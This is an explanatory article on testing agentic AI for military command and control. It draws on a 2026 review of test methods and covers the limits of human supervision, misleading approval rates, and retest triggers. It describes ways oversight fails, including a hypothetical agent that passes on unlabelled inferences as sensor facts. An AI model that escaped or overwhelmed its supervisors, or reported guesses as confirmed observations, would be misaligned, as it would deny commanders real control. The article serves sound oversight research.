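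The announcement says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. It says there will be "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but not how testers will measure whether commanders catch bad options. The Pentagon's AI testing manual excludes generative AI, so if the agents use it, testers will not have the manual's instructions either.

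Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods could support such promises. Command and control is the work of directing military forces, including planning, assigning units and adjusting orders. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what the methods assume about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argued that agents weaken all of them:

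| What testers usually assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behavior into types and test a sample of each | It puts together new actions from its goal and tools |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The system's connections stay as tested | It can gain tools, databases and helper agents after certification |
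| Repeated trials reveal one stable pattern | A small variation early on can alter every later step |
| Results hold until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behavior without a new version |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents pass one another free-form text that nobody specified in advance |
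| An operator can notice bad behavior and stop it | It may be too fast, changeable or hard to understand |

An example from the paper shows why sampling types of behavior can fail. An agent proposes moving two units. One move shifts a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" might examine only the harmless one.

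An agent's memory can make test results out of date without anyone noticing. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one watch officer replaces another, the agent passes on its inferences along with what the sensors observed, without labeling them as inferences. Suppose it inferred on Monday that a silent vessel was a fishing boat. By Thursday, a new officer may take that inference for a confirmed identification. The software version hasn't changed, so a rule that requires retesting after each new version would not apply.

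Variation between runs also complicates user tests. If two headquarters staffs give the same agent the same problem, they may receive different plans, and a tester can't easily tell whether the better result came from better staff or a better plan. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record an agent's outside interactions and replay them. Testers could use a recording to show every staff the same recommendations, including the same mistakes. The staffs couldn't get new answers to follow-up questions from a recording, so testers would also need some live runs.

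The paper's argument is persuasive, but it is mostly an inference from how agents work and what test methods require. Richard and colleagues did not test an agent with a military staff, and they relied on public documents, so classified programs or informal practices may already address some of the gaps. The paper gives reasons to doubt that an ordinary test before fielding would be enough to show that Agent Network is safe, but it does not show that Agent Network is unsafe.

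### Supervisability

Richard and colleagues call the last assumption in the table *supervisability*. A system is supervisable if a human operator can actually control what it does. The operator must understand how the system behaves, know what is happening, and have the authority and time to intervene before harm occurs.

Suppose an agent proposes moving troops and a staff officer reviews each proposal. To supervise the agent, the officer has to know that it treats a unit with a late status report as unavailable, and notice when a proposal depends on a late report. The officer must also be allowed to reject the proposal and have time to do so before the order goes out.

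How much time an officer has to check each of an AI agent's proposals depends partly on how many it makes. If each check takes two minutes, one officer can check 30 proposals an hour. That is enough if the agent makes 20 an hour on a quiet day, but if it makes 120 an hour during a battle, the officer can check only a quarter of them. A test on a quiet day would therefore be weak evidence of how well officers can supervise the agent in battle, when mistakes are most dangerous.

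Richard and colleagues identify this problem but do not assess whether current methods could produce the necessary evidence. They give two reasons. Supervisability depends on the operator and system together, so studying it requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on a system appropriately without first measuring how the system behaves. They call supervisability the largest gap and conclude that, until there are criteria for it, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator is exercising control.

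Testers need a measured baseline, but they can do some work with users before they have one. They could keep an agent unchanged for a week, plant errors in its proposals, and count how many of the errors officers catch in time at different rates of output. The result would apply only to that version, but it could show that one officer can't handle 120 proposals an hour.

The number of agents may be a problem too. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) quotes a defense intelligence security official, not directly involved in Agent Network, who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article says that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If each office builds its own agents, results from testing one office's staff may barely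 apply to another's.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Once an agent is in service, the easiest thing to count is how often people approve its recommendations. Richard and colleagues warn that the rate can rise because the system has improved or because approval has become routine. These two invented cases have the same approval rate:

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
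|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Share the reviewer checks | 100% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Approval rate | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 2 | 182 |

Both reviewers catch nine in ten of the mistakes they check and never reject a correct recommendation, but the inattentive one approves 91 times as many mistakes as the attentive one. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) notes that a high approval rate may also mean that people independently reached the same answers as the AI.

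Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording their reasons. This would help developers find faults, but it would not distinguish between the two reviewers in the table, because each rejects 18 recommendations, all for good reasons, and the log doesn't include the mistakes nobody caught.

Telling the two cases apart requires examining the recommendations that reviewers approved. If an independent team rechecked 50 of them at random, it would probably find no mistakes in the first case and about nine in the second. In war, the team may not know whether a recommendation was right, so the team could also plant errors, with a technical block to keep those errors from becoming real orders. Logs of which evidence a reviewer opened before approving can also help.

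### Keeping the evidence current

Freezing the software is the simplest way to keep a test result relevant. If the gunner's vehicle still runs the version that testers used, a later change in the crew's performance can't come from an update. But performance can still change because the crew's habits change, experienced gunners leave, or the enemy adapts. Freezing an agent's memory could also defeat its purpose. The naval agent, for example, is useful because it carries the tactical picture from one watch to the next.

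Richard and colleagues describe a way to allow some change while keeping a fixed reference. Testers save a copy of the certified system and periodically give it a sample of the inputs that the working system receives. If the two respond differently, the working system has changed since the test. The comparison does not show whether the officer using the system has noticed the change, or whether the change is harmful, since the system may have learned something useful.

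Retest triggers are changes, specified in advance, that send a system back to testers. A trigger can be a new model, a new data source, or a measured change in behavior. Richard and colleagues also suggest borrowing from medical-device regulation, where a manufacturer can get advance approval for a limited range of changes. For the gunner's software, that range should depend on more than accuracy. An update that raises accuracy to 97% should still trigger a crew test if the software makes more mistakes over the river.

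Changes in operators' behavior can also trigger a retest. Suppose crews check 80% of labels during the original test, and the Army decides to retest if checking falls by ten percentage points. The software must compare each month's rate with the original 80%. If it compared each month only with the month before, checking could fall by three points a month, to 44% after a year, without triggering a retest. Nobody has established how large a change should trigger a retest, which Richard and colleagues list as a major unresolved question. Once a retest is triggered, testers still have to find out why operators are behaving differently.

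Giving test results an expiry date covers changes that no retest trigger detects. The Army already does something similar with people, since gunnery crews have to requalify at intervals even if their vehicle hasn't changed. A crew test of the vehicle's automatic mode might expire after six months, or sooner if half the trained gunners leave. The expiry date forces someone to check the operators again only if a named official has the authority to turn the mode off when no new test has been done. The evaluators who found Patriot's training problems did not have that authority.

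A staged release can test how operators adapt to an update. Suppose 12 crews have used the old software for several months. The Army could give the new version to six crews chosen at random, then run all 12 through the same exercise with aircraft over the valley, the river and open country. Each version would make its own typical mistakes. If the crews with the new version missed more of their software's mistakes than the other crews did, the Army could hold back the update or tell crews where the new version makes mistakes that the old one didn't.

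Testers should measure performance in the first few days after an update and again some weeks later. In Bansal and colleagues' game, performance was disrupted after an update and then settled again, so a single late test could miss the most dangerous period. With six crews in each group, testers could detect a large difference but not a rare failure. Soldiers who move between vehicles during the trial would have to remember which version they were using.

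Logs from the whole fleet could then show whether the crews' habits had changed, by recording how often gunners open the radar picture, how long they take and which labels they override. Gunners have no time to type a reason during an eight-second engagement, so crews would have to give reasons afterward, when they may not remember them accurately. Overrides alone would not reveal the new fault, because gunners who trust the labels on aircraft over the river will not override them. Testers could find the fault by comparing a sample of the accepted river labels with the aircraft's actual identities.
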